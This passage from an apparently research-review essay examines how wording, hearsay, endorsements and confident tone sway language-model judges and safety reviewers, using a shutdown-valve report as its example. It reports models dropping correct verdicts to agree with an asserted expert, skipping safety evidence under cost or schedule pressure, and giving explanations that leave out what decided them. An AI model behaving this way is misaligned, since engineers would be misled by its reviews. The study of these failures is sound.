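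Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Information that the model had "learned" moved its estimates in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 configurations, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information came from "someone". The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference.

It is sensible to discount hearsay somewhat, because an anonymous person may be mistaken. The dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate, so it can't show whether the discount was the right size. But in seven configurations hearsay also moved the estimate in the wrong direction more often, which doubt about the speaker would not usually justify.

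In a safety report, the more important risk is that a model will discount a supplier's claims too little. When a supplier writes "engineers tested the valve in wet gas", the statement is still the supplier's claim, even without "the supplier says that" in front of it. If Jhang's result carries over, a model would give the plain version somewhat more weight than the attributed one.

### Verdicts announced in advance

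A model judge that can inspect the evidence has less reason to rely on anyone's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested such judges. The judge had to decide whether an AI agent had succeeded at a task such as repairing software or moving a database. The judge could read a full record of the agent's work and, depending on the task, run code, query the database or inspect files.

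Each judge assessed the same work three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned some correct verdicts in every combination of four judges and five task sets, and up to 40% in one combination, so access to the environment did not remove the effect.

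In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, whether or not it saw the note. It scored the work 0.99 without the note, but gave it 0.70 and failed it when the note was included. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, meaning that the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it to agree with the expert. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% in Claude Opus 4.7. The two open models more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence. The exact shares are uncertain because other language models classified the changes, with Opus 4.7 itself breaking ties.

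The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, which suggests that a long investigation doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. This doesn't prove that investigating made them more suggestible, because difficult cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt.

The note can also help. Across all five sets of tasks, it overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts but corrected 30% of its wrong ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time on its own and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the notes, the notes improve its accuracy only if they are right more than about 71% of the time. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 84%. Deferring to the note is therefore harder to justify for a capable judge that can check the facts than for a model guessing at exam questions. Only about a third of the corrections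 came from better investigation, so in most cases the judge had agreed with a note that happened to be right.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false note of success, so judges condemned good work more readily than they approved bad work. This would be reassuring for safety if it held generally, but the exception was a set of software repairs, where the agents had often run tests that their own work passed. A supplier's safety report also contains tests that the supplier's product passed, so judges may respond to it more as they did to the software repairs than to the other tasks. The tasks are closer to engineering than exam questions are, but none involved equipment whose failure could injure someone.

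### Confident tone with the source held fixed

Brown and colleagues also varied the confidence of the note while keeping its source the same. Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed work and marked which types of error they contained. In different versions of the note, an error was "definitely", "likely" or "apparently" present, or "might" be. The more confident the wording, the more errors Sonnet marked. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

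Some of this response is reasonable, since a careful expert says "definitely" more often when the evidence is strong, but a supplier can write it regardless of the evidence. The test covered only one model and only claims that something was wrong, so it can't show whether confident praise would make a judge miss a fault.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested praise as well as criticism. Seven model judges scored answers on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without added wording that left the substance unchanged. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

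| Added wording | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The answer has been "carefully revised and professionally refined" | +0.78 |
| A few neutral, scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 |
| 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 |

The claim about careful revision was the only favourable wording that clearly raised scores, and it is the one most similar to "validated to the highest standards". Scholarly language had much less effect, and the reported approval of other reviewers lowered scores. Criticism changed scores more than praise did for all seven judges. For GPT-4.1, unfavourable cues lowered the score by 0.36 points on average, while five kinds of favourable cue raised it by 0.02.

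Xu and colleagues also looked inside three open models for the source of these shifts. Each cue moved the model's internal signals in a characteristic direction. Artificially adding this movement biased the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it returned the scores of altered answers close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The movement can therefore cause the biased scores, but it may also carry useful information. For example, if 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, a lower score might be right.

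Precise numbers can convey confidence too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention. One source was an analyst, and the researchers varied both the analyst's estimate (75% or 49% retention, for example) and the support for it. In some versions, the analyst reported a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, although a sample of that size would give roughly 73% to 77%. The equivalent for the valve would be a claim that 1,000 trials put the failure rate between 0.399% and 0.401%, when the real interval is 0.11% to 1.02%.

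Across three such scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 discounted the impossible ones somewhat, scoring 0.58 and 0.48. Yet when Pradhan and Goley showed the retention claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Unsuitable statistical jargon had little influence, but the models failed to check numbers that accompanied a sensible description of a method, which is how a misleading safety report would probably present them.

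### Endorsements from interested parties

An endorser who benefits from a sale may approve valves that a neutral one would reject. In the Bayesian calculation, this raises the probability that an inadequate valve would be endorsed, so the endorsement should count for less. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) argues that unsupported claims of expertise or good faith carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's, because a speaker can make them just as easily when they are false. One example is a supplier's description of its own validators as "world-leading".

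People seem to consider an adviser's motives when deciding how much of the advice to accept. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model best described how they do this. The evidence that language models do the same is weaker. When Guo and colleagues attributed a suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", Qwen and Gemma gave it much less weight than one attributed to a dog, but it still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.5. A suggestion from a source that is trying to mislead should lower those odds. In a separate test, they put suggestions from a professor or a dog inside a retrieved document and added a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the suggestions' influence but did not remove it.

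A supplier is not malicious, and its interest in approval is usually obvious without a warning. A similar interest is harder to spot in an institute that looks independent but depends on the supplier for its income. A reviewer who reads "independently validated" therefore needs to know who paid for the validation, which tests the report leaves out, and how often the validators have rejected a product. If the trial results are inconclusive and the reviewer can't answer those questions from the report, "uncertain" is a better verdict than "yes".

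## Tests on deployment decisions and safety reviews

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests whether language models ask for missing safety evidence before making a decision. In its benchmark, SAFE, a model plays a professional who has to decide whether to deploy an AI system, such as one that helps emergency departments decide whom to treat first. The model can inspect safety evidence or deploy at once. After seeing what the evidence shows, it can halt the deployment, proceed, or proceed with a partial fix.

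### Whether models look before they deploy

A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch costs 150, and a delayed or cancelled deployment earns nothing. Tafveez wrote scenarios for healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery, and varied four things:

- the chance that inspection would reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%)
- the severity of the problem (four levels, from a mislabelled setting to bias against a protected group)
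- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that it could trigger a review and cancel the project)
- the presentation of the evidence (three versions)

The five fields combine to make 900 scenarios. Four models answered each scenario five times. The table shows how often they inspected when the prompt offered a named report.

| Model | All scenarios | Lowest to highest severity | 10% to 70% chance of a problem |
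|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, while raising the severity changed it by as much as 74 points. The highest severity level also introduced a different kind of harm, one with legal consequences, but most of the increase in the inspection rate came between the two middle levels.

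Models also inspected much less often when inspection carried a points penalty. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models inspected every time when there was no penalty. A 60-point penalty cut the rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez included some scenarios because models had often skipped inspection in them before, so these figures probably exaggerate the penalty's general effect.

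The payoffs explain part of the weak response to probability. Suppose an undetected problem would certainly cause a failure, and inspection would certainly reveal it. If p is the chance of a problem, skipping inspection earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting at a cost of c points, and halting if there is a problem, earns 100(1 − p) − c. Inspection is therefore worthwhile if c is below 150p, which is 15 points when p is 10% and 105 points when p is 70%. A model that followed this rule would inspect at two of the four numerical costs when p is 10% and at all four when p is 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. But if the only possible problem is a harmless labelling error, inspection is never worthwhile, however likely the error is. If only the two higher levels of severity could cause a failure, the average rise would be about 25 percentage points,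 not much more than Sonnet's 21.

The results for cost may not apply to a shutdown valve, where a failure could kill someone. If the penalty for such a failure were 10,000 points instead of 150, by the same calculation a 60-point inspection would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem exceeded 0.6%. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with losses of that size to find out whether models still skip the evidence.

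One model, o3, was also less likely to inspect when told that fixing a problem might delay or cancel the project. Inspection was free, and any problem would have to be fixed. With the warning about delay or cancellation, o3 inspected 40% of the time, compared with 86% without it. GPT-5.5 and Opus inspected every time under either wording. The warning gave o3 new information about the consequences, so this is not a framing effect, but a supplier's schedule could put similar pressure on a safety review.

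### A named report or a pile of records

The three presentations described the evidence differently. One offered a named document, such as a clinical validation report. Another said such a report might exist in the project's records. The third mentioned only old records and background materials that might contain something relevant.

Changing the presentation did not change whether the model inspected in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios, depending on the model and the two versions compared. For each model, Tafveez then selected 25 cases in which the model had skipped the background records, from scenarios where it had inspected more often under one of the report versions. Replacing the records with a report changed 12 to 20 of the 25 decisions (48% to 80%) from "skip" to "inspect".

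Tafveez chose cases in which presentation had already seemed to matter, so these higher figures do not measure how often it changes a decision. They show that presentation can determine the outcome when a model is close to its threshold. Some of the changes could also be random, since a model near its threshold may decide differently when given the same prompt again. A different edit, which raised the probability of a problem to 70%, changed only 9% to 30% of skips in three of the models. That suggests random variation does not explain most of the effect, though the cases with that edit were not chosen for being close calls.

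The descriptions are not fully equivalent either. To mention records instead of a report, Tafveez had to reword the sentences about probability and severity. A clinical validation report also sounds more useful than old records, since its title implies that somebody tested the system. A model that pays more readily for the report may be making a sensible inference about its contents.

That defence is weaker for another result. All four models inspected slightly more often when a report might exist than when one was definitely available, although a search that might find nothing should be worth less. In the uncertain case, the models were told they would not know whether the report existed "unless you check", which may have encouraged them to check.

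### Reasons that leave out the presentation

Each model had to explain its decision in three to five sentences. Tafveez checked whether the explanations after each edit mentioned the changed factor. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Edit | Skips that became inspections | Explanations that mentioned the edited factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection became free | 91% to 100% | 97% to 100% |
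| The possible problem became more severe | 79% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| A report replaced the background records | 48% to 80% | 20% to 68% |
| The chance of a problem rose to 70% | 9% to 66% | 92% to 97% (Sonnet only) |

Sonnet mentioned the higher probability almost every time but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. Changes in presentation often altered the decision but were often missing from the explanation.

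A model's explanation can omit how the prompt presented the case without being deceptive. The model sees only one version of the prompt, so it can't compare wordings, and a number is easier to cite than a style of description. An engineer who checks the explanation for signs of framing could easily find none, even when framing decided the verdict. A reliable check requires running the other version of the prompt.

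The models were more dependable once they had seen a serious problem, and they halted in 88% to 100% of cases where the finding called for it. When they proposed partial fixes, a classifier model labelled the fix too vague or generic in 94% of cases for o3, 91% for GPT-5.5, 64% for Opus and 20% for Sonnet. These shares are approximate, since the classifier's labels for explanations from this stage matched those of two human coders only 68% and 81% of the time.

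### "Already running" and "proposed"

A safety review may assess a system already in service or a proposed one. People often prefer whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes this bias from omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for status quo bias in advice related to climate change. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts, in which a political staffer asks about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new idea, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

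The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and ran each with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, presenting the plan once as new and once as already in place. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses. They supported the plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

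DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that the models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. This wording exaggerates the effect, because 7.5 is an odds ratio and 70% is only about twice 34%. The difference of 36 percentage points is still large.

A tendency to answer "no" could explain part of the result. In the turbine example, both questions ask about making a change, so a chatbot with this tendency would preserve the existing situation each time. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that had a stronger omission bias than people, and a bias towards "yes" or "no" that people did not have. Researchers could separate omission bias from a tendency to say "no" by also asking whether to keep the current arrangement, since answering "no" would then favour change.

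"Already running" and "proposed" often imply different facts that matter to a safety decision. A valve that has been in service for five years has an operating record, and somebody presumably approved it. Removing it may mean shutting down the gas line or leaving the line unprotected for a time. Given only that the valve is "in service", a model may reasonably assume some of this.

These differences affect what the plant should do, but not what the 1,000 trials show. A model should therefore give the same answer to "Do these trials show that the valve meets the limit?" whether the valve is in a warehouse or on the gas line. It could still advise against installing a new valve but recommend leaving an identical one in place until a replacement arrives.

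A reviewer can also calculate the risk of making a change. Suppose that replacing the valve carries a 1% chance of an accident as serious as a failure to close, and that the new valve fails on 0.1% of demands instead of 0.4%. The new valve lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points per demand, so the replacement is worthwhile if the plant expects at least four demands. A model that has these figures and still recommends keeping the old valve for the next 100 demands is giving too much weight to the existing arrangement.

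Status quo bias could make a model cautious about unproven equipment and lenient about old equipment with known faults. Wynes similarly suggests in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that a preference for the status quo might be useful for proven medical advice. To measure the bias in a safety review, researchers could describe a valve that workers fitted yesterday and one they will fit tomorrow, with the same trial results, no operating record and the same cost of reversing the decision. Matching these details would remove most legitimate reasons for different advice.

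### Models as reviewers of assurance cases

The evaluation by Yu and colleagues in November 2025 comes closer to a real safety review. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four human-written assurance cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for part of a self-driving system. After converting the diagrams into structured text, they asked each model to check whether the evidence supported the claims, the structure was sound, the wording was clear, and the argument could withstand objections.

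Each model reviewed each case five times under three sets of instructions, for a total of 960 reviews. One set gave only basic instructions, another added steps to follow, and the third added the steps and a worked example. The models rated each case from 1 (no changes needed) to 5 (totally flawed).

The average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models did not agree on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A supplier whose assurance case got a poor rating from one model could therefore not expect a similar rating from another.

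The instructions also changed the ratings. Adding the steps made the average rating worse in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and criterion. For example, GPT-4.1's rating for structure worsened from 2.7 to 3.45. The steps told the models to identify issues, describe them and suggest improvements, which may have helped them find real faults or encouraged them to report faults that weren't there. Although the evidence in the assurance cases stayed the same, the steps changed the task, so the shift is not a framing effect.

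The pump's assurance case used the label G3 for two claims, one that the design addressed the risk of giving too much of the drug and the other that it addressed the risk of giving too little. Only the second had supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim lacked support, but Gemini wrongly reported that both lacked support. All four models sometimes invented problems and missed real ones, including claims that the case explicitly marked as unfinished.

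Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not replace them. The four models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The researchers had no agreed list of faults to grade the reviews against, because companies rarely publish such material. One assessor rated all 960 reviews, using guidelines developed with a second assessor. The study is therefore better evidence that the models disagreed than of how often each was right.

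### Panels of simulated experts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a panel of models to estimate how much confidence reviewers should have in an assurance case. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability in each round and stopped when the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed less. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasting website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel also gave less extreme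 probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Barrett and colleagues then had the panel assess eight doubts about a safety case for an AI system that people might use in cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth 19%. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

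Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same errors, whereas 50 human experts would bring different knowledge to a panel. From the second round on, every copy also sees the group's earlier estimates, which could act as anchors. Barrett and colleagues list anchoring among the biases that can distort a safety case, but their repetitions could not show whether anchoring affected the panel.

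The wording of the doubts could matter too. The panel gave 71% to one that the researchers summarise as "cyber risks may outpace monitoring". A second panel could estimate the probability that monitoring will keep pace with the risks. If the two estimates added up to much more or less than 100%, the wording would have affected at least one of them.

Even small shifts would matter, because an assurance case combines many claims. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument with seven independent, necessary parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. If unfavourable wording lowered each estimate by one percentage point, to 98.3%, overall confidence would fall to about 89%. However, in a study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view.

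### Confirmation bias in human-written cases

The assurance cases that models review may already be one-sided. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and whoever writes an assurance case usually starts with the claim that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes research suggesting that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. This criticism goes back at least to Leveson in 2011, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) adds that the risk is greater when a company treats the case as paperwork and writes it after the design is finished.

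Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation used for an argument affects its structure. The most common notation is a diagram of the hierarchy of claims and evidence. BlackBerry QNX, which supplies software for safety-critical systems, cites some evidence that this layout encourages confirmation bias, because the analyst looks for an argument that the system is safe. Yu and colleagues chose only cases in this notation, so they always gave their models an argument for safety.

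Confirmation bias can affect which tests the supplier runs, which results it includes, and how it words them. A model that resists framing can therefore still be misled by a missing test.

An assurance case can also depend on one person's judgement in many places. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) built an example assurance case for a train control system, using 42 pieces of evidence. A fictional engineer had approved almost all the verification reports, including a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. Casting doubt on that engineer's approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by about 68%. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a language model could search for such weak points. But a model that treated each approval as independent evidence would count the same person's judgement many times.

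### No direct test on engineered systems

None of these studies or the earlier experiments on framing, anchoring, order and endorsement presented the same safety evidence to a model in two ways and asked whether to approve an aircraft, reactor, train, car or medical device. Yu and colleagues used assurance cases for a medical device and driving systems, but did not vary how the cases presented their evidence. Tafveez varied the presentation, but used short, invented scenarios about software. The evidence that wording can change a model's recommendation comes mainly from advice about personal decisions. Tests in which models judged the work of AI agents provide the evidence that stating a verdict can make a model reverse a correct judgement.

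Researchers could use the painkiller pump for a direct test by preparing one version of its assurance case with no evidence about overdoses and another with adequate evidence. They would word the test results in each version as passes or as failures, always giving the number of trials and the required limit, and ask a model whether the pump should enter service. Approving the incomplete version would be wrong under either wording, so the researchers could count unsafe approvals as well as changed verdicts.

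As with valve trials that produce no failures, such a test would need about 3,000 reviews without an unsafe approval to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unsafe approvals is below one in 1,000. The reviews would also have to cover many systems, because 3,000 reviews of the pump would show only how the model handles that pump.

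## What reduces the effects

The surest way to stop a model from responding to a difference in wording is to remove the difference before the model reads the text. Other remedies are to warn the model, ask it for several answers, or retrain it. Researchers have tested these remedies on personal advice, exam questions and social judgements, but apparently not on safety reports.

### Putting every probability into one form

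Zhang and colleagues tested canonicalization, which rewrites every probability into one standard form before the model gives its verdict. They used 32 of their scenarios and three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test had four steps:

1. They rewrote each scenario as an ordinary message from a user, with a gap for the probability.
2. In the unprotected prompts, they filled the gap with either the chance of success or the chance of failure.
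3. In the canonical prompts, they filled it with one sentence that gave both, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome.
4. They ran every prompt three times and compared the verdicts within each matched pair.

They also tried a "frame-robust" instruction, which kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them.

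| Prompt | Category change | Direct reversal | Average risk shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.20% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| Frame-robust instruction | 22.83% | 1.56% | 0.154 |
| Canonicalization | 6.68% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

Canonicalization rewrote the success and failure versions as the same sentence. Category changes fell to 6.68%, about the level of same-prompt variability (7.12%). This was almost bound to happen because the model received the same prompt twice. The 6.68% is in effect another measurement of same-prompt variability. The experiment doesn't test the harder task of finding and correctly rewriting every probability in a long report.

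The standard sentence also has a frame, because it always mentions the favourable outcome first. If models give more weight to whatever comes first, canonicalization would make them equally lenient towards every supplier. That is fairer than rewarding the supplier who chose the better wording, but it could still let bad valves through. Zhang and colleagues' results show how often the verdicts matched, but not whether the canonical verdicts were closer to those for the success wording or the failure wording. Researchers could find out by adding a second standard sentence that puts the unfavourable outcome first. This is worth checking because, in DeKay's experiments on people, complete descriptions of both outcomes narrowed the framing gap but didn't close it.

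Rewriting can also introduce errors. "99.6% reliability" may be a guaranteed minimum, in which case changing it to "0.4% of trials failed" would invent a test result. A standard form for safety reports also has to include the number of trials.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

A general warning about bias is easy to add to a prompt, but it seems to do little. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases, with and without a request to "keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning". With the warning, the answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and no bias disappeared. The warning could even do harm if an engineer trusts a verdict more because it includes a careful discussion of bias.

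The frame-robust instruction was more specific and apparently more useful. If same-prompt variability stayed at about 7%, the instruction removed roughly two fifths of the disagreement that the wording had caused. Direct reversals became slightly more common, but there were too few to show that the instruction caused the increase.

Reasoning does not reliably reduce these effects either. Ge and colleagues' reasoning models were steady when they chose between gambles with stated payoffs, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no such advantage in managerial decisions. Kraishan gave seven models 30 decisions that tested six biases, and set different limits on how long the reasoning models could think. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. However, the length of reasoning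 varied little for some models. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whenever its reasoning was on, whatever the limit.

Kraishan also found that all seven models tended to respond to framing in the opposite direction from people. But in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, all seven models gave higher risk scores under the loss wording, as people would be expected to. An engineer therefore can't correct for framing by assuming that presenting a pass rate always makes a model too lenient.

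A short instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising for reducing anchoring. When Kraishan gave the models this instruction, average anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions. With so few questions, the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). One model showed more anchoring with the instruction.

### Asking for several estimates

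People sometimes make better estimates if they guess more than once and average the guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether the same is true of language models. In the main experiment, a model gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates in a single answer. Of the 45 statistical tests Jhang planned in advance across five model configurations, only 11 confirmed an effect in a clear direction, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter.

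Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the model's average error by 10.7 percentage points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task by 4.2 points.

The results for anchoring were just as mixed. With anchors from a random-number generator, asking for five estimates instead of one reduced the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B, which had been copying the anchor almost completely, from 0.95 to 0.34. The same change raised the index of gpt-oss-120b, which the anchor had barely affected, from 0.04 to 0.20.

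A later experiment compared four ways of asking on four models, again including Qwen3-8B. In some problems, the model had to update a probability after new evidence. In others, it had to calculate an overall success rate from a prompt that gave either success rates or failure rates. The table shows averages in percentage points.

| Measure | One direct estimate | Arithmetic steps first | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
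|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on updating problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking models for several estimates nearly eliminated the framing gap but made them worse at updating probabilities. Also asking them to weight the estimates increased all three figures. The apparent benefit of weighted estimates on framing problems came mainly from Gemma 4. With Gemma 4 excluded, weighted estimates raised the average error on those problems by 2.8 points compared with a direct answer.

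Working through the arithmetic worked best on every measure, which suggests that framing has little influence once a model calculates the answer. The form of the instruction still matters. In an earlier, exploratory test with unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13, Jhang made models fill in a template with a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. The template increased GPT-4o-mini's framing gap from 13 to 33 points but reduced that of Nvidia's Nemotron from 22 to 11.

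### Asking in both frames

An engineer can give a model the pass-rate report in one conversation and the failure-rate report in another, then compare the verdicts. If the reports contain the same counts and requirement but the verdicts still differ over repeated runs, the model is responding to something other than the evidence. The engineer can't tell from this difference which verdict is wrong, and has no reason to think the correct answer is halfway between them, so they should settle the question by calculation or further investigation.

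Agreement justifies much less confidence, because the model could have overlooked the same problem both times or the verdicts could have matched by chance. Elkins and Chun suggest that developers could block a model from deployment if its endorsement rate varies too much between wordings, for example by 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that approved every valve or rejected every valve would pass this check with a perfect score of 0.

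A plant could also require a "yes" under both wordings before it installs a valve. Suppose a model wrongly approves an inadequate valve 10% of the time after reading the pass rate and 2% of the time after reading the failure rate. If these errors were independent, the model would wrongly approve the valve under both wordings only 0.2% of the time. But if it misreads the same table in both reports, that rate could be as high as 2%, which is no better than using the failure wording alone. The rule would also reject some adequate valves. If the model approves an adequate valve 95% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, and the verdicts are independent, both would be "yes" only 76% of the time.

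*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a guideline for answering both versions consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. Lim and colleagues tested the method mainly on eight small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about social stereotypes. On one question set, BBQ, the average bias score fell by 93% and the difference in bias between the two framings fell by 92%.

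The opposite frame accounted for only part of this improvement. On a different test, which measured harmful responses, the gap between framings in Llama-3.1-8B was initially 3.1 percentage points. It fell to 2.4 when the model revised its answer, 1.9 when it also wrote a guideline, and 1.7 when it considered the opposite frame as well. But revision alone widened the same model's framing gap on BBQ's gender questions from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

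The BBQ result is hard to apply to safety because the questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". Any method that made a model say "Unknown" more often would improve both scores. A safety reviewer that answered "uncertain" to every report would also be consistent, but it would be useless to an engineer who had supplied enough evidence for a decision.

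### Hiding endorsements and earlier scores

Hiding an endorsement from a model is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studied disputes between the user and another person. Models tend to side with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. To counter this, the models could consult a copy of themselves that saw "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "my side" and "their side".

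The models rarely queried the copy without prompting, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. Christian and Mazor therefore supplied the copy's answer themselves, and a Qwen model followed it in 85% of cases and a GPT model in 79%. This reduced sycophancy much more than simpler interventions did, but didn't eliminate it, because the models sometimes rejected the copy's answer in the user's favour. In a safety review, the engineer could avoid that problem by directly using the verdict of the copy, which was not given the endorsement.

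The engineer should delete phrases such as "validated to the highest standards" but keep the number of trials the institute ran, their results and its record of rejecting products, because these details are useful evidence. The engineer can also withhold draft risk scores until the model has given its own. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many of an older model's errors when it couldn't see the older model's label.

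### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training changes the model instead of the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested one version on exam questions. The model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to respond to the altered question as it did to the plain one. This training raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2%, but accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

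The training answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions dropped to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions less often than before the training.

A good remedy would make a model ignore wrong suggestions but still use correct ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four forms of consistency training on two small models and found that none did this. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In a safety review, a model trained this way could discount a strict institute's warning as much as a supplier's praise for its own product.

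The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues put it before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A model trained to ignore praise in a report's summary might still respond to the same praise in the closing paragraph. Training with suggestions in several positions helped, but it did not teach the models to tell good suggestions from bad. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising experiment, which used suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers in every case.

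Consistency training would have a further problem with framing, because a valve report has no neutral wording. The developer would have to choose the model's answer to one wording as the target for the other. If the model is too lenient when the report gives the pass rate, and the developer chooses that answer, training will make the model too lenient when the report gives the failure rate as well.

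### The valve report from start to finish

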